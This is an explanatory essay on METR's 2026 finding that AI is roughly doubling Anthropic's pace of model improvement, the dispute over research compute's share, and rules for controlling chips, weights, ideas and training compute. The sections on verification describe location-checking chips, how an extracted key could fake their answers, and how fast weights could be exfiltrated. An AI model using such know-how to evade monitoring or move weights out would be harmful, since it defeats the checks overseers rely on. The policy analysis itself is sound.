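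From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees to find out whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

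Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index covers mainly tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

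METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered too in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate without it. Outsiders cannot check the guess because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

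Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and training compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments has not sped up, labour has to become nine times as productive. Cotra estimates around ten times today because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

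This surprised many forecasters. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that METR gives AI too much credit because a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips. A researcher who can write ten times as much code needs more compute to test it. METR's statement about training compute does not settle this, because companies can run far more experiments without speeding up the growth of their final training runs. The calculation has four steps:

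1. Software progress follows Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute.
2. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company also has an incentive to use *K* times as much research compute. For *K* = 2, the extra labour speeds up progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46 times, and the extra compute by 2^0.45, or 1.37 times. Together they double it.
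3. In logarithms, AI gets 55% of the credit for this doubling and compute gets 45%.
4. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the whole acceleration and research compute 36%. Other causes account for the remaining 20%.

The result depends heavily on the second step, which describes what a company would want to do. Chips are expensive, and Anthropic also needs them for training and to serve its customers. AI's share would be 57% if research compute had grown only by √*K*, and the full 80% if research compute had grown no faster than before.

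Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the opposite view of what happened, that only the growth of labour has accelerated and the growth of compute has not. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Steady growth, however fast, was already contributing to the old rate of progress, so it cannot explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's view requires research compute to have grown faster than before, perhaps because Anthropic moved chips from other work. The total spending doesn't show whether research compute did grow faster.

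If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence for a software-only explosion. With a fixed stock of research compute, doubling labour would make progress 1.46 times as fast, instead of twice as fast. In the simple model above, *r* would then have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating. The true threshold would be lower if better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments. Davidson thinks that METR's findings rule out the strongest claim about bottlenecks, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

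Tadepalli also concludes that regulators should consider restricting research compute. Such a limit would have less effect if AI's own work had caused nearly all of the acceleration.

### Controlling chips, weights and ideas

Chips are the easiest of the three to control, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that they stay there. Later, chips could prove their location by answering messages from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer from somewhere else.

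Inspectors who know where chips are still need a way to check what the chips are used for. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun parts of it on computers that both sides trust. Another option is to give groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. This would prevent large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data about changes to the weights. The chips could still answer users' questions, since that requires only text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most such methods needed years of development.

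Weights are harder to control because they are so easy to copy. The four-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about three hours. Limiting the connection to one megabyte per second would still let a great deal of text through, but the transfer would take 16 days, giving guards more time to notice it. Once a copy is outside, nobody can recall it, and its use is limited mainly by whether the holder has enough chips to run it. Guarding the weights also does not stop competitors from distilling a model by training on its ordinary answers.

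Ideas are the hardest to contain. A researcher who changes jobs can take a new training method with her in her head. Redactions like those in METR's report usually only delay the spread of such methods. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that developers of cheaper open models have often matched the abilities of leading models in less than a year.

Whether poorer developers fully catch up with richer ones depends on how people measure ability. Suppose a rich developer increases its compute faster than a poor one, but both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between their scores eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of short programming tasks done correctly. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last or grow. If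 a danger requires only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to design one particular weapon, that ability will probably spread to many developers, and rules for a few large companies will only delay it. If the danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else, those companies are the right ones to regulate.

### Compute thresholds and other rules

Governments and companies have tried or proposed rules of each kind.

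| Target | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | US export controls on AI chips | Smuggling, and algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Training compute | The EU's AI Act (2024), with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law (2025), with 10²⁶ | Capable models trained with less |
| Weights | A US rule on exporting closed models' weights, announced in January 2025 and abandoned that May | No effect after a leak or an open release |
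| Ideas | A proposed treaty banning some research on algorithms | Hard to enforce, and a burden on ordinary science |
| Pace of progress | Anthropic's own safety policy | Reliance on a company's private data |

Regulators like to base thresholds on training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But these thresholds work only if compute is a good guide to capability. GPT-4 is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are also below the Californian threshold, though they are far more capable than GPT-4.

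backslashN called this "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One of them, known as Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If a leading model takes less compute than its planners assumed, smaller, hidden groups of chips become dangerous sooner. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for 10²⁶ FLOP but less than two months for 10²⁵.

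Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's newer methods would cut this to a third. Matching Fable 5 would then take 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold at that level would only just cover it. Another improvement of the same size would bring the compute needed well below the threshold.

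A threshold on training compute also misses capability gained in other ways. A small model distilled from a large one may have taken little compute to train, and a company can get better answers from an existing model by running it longer on each question. Scher and Thiergart expected that agreements might eventually have to cover inference and post-training.

Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by using the pace of progress instead. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause and growth in compute or other inputs is not. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently" do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*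 (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an earlier warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the models posed little catastrophic risk.

The dispute between METR and Tadepalli therefore matters for the rule. If much of the speed-up came from faster growth in research compute, Anthropic could argue that it has not met the condition about causes, even though its models are improving just as fast.

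### What scale-dependent improvements mean for policy

The case for capping the size of training runs is stronger if improvements in AI depend on scale. One proposed treaty would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so that after five years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. They would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, a step they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

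But part of the threefold fall came from growth in compute budgets, which the cap would stop. Forethought calculates that at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months, or rose 1.9-fold a year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, a tenth as much as the drafters fear. Even that rate may overstate future gains, because nearly all of the fixed-budget gain came from the switch to transformers. A cap could then remain effective for years with a weaker ban on research, or none.

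Scale dependence has the opposite effect on plans that let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. *AI 2040*, for example, proposes slowing algorithmic progress while raising the largest training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that better algorithms would then become too obvious to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, and researchers would need little skill to notice. If an undiscovered design's advantage over the transformer grew with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, this millionfold increase in compute would make that advantage more than 100 times larger.

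Both arguments rest mostly on evidence about pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scales, but nobody has measured this cleanly. Anthropic's progress with less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that algorithms and data can still improve models a great deal when training runs grow slowly, which is a reason for caution about caps. But Anthropic made those improvements with large and growing amounts of compute for experiments, which a cap on individual training runs would not limit. Limiting that compute too, as Tadepalli suggests, would mean monitoring thousands of small experiments that could each be far below any threshold.
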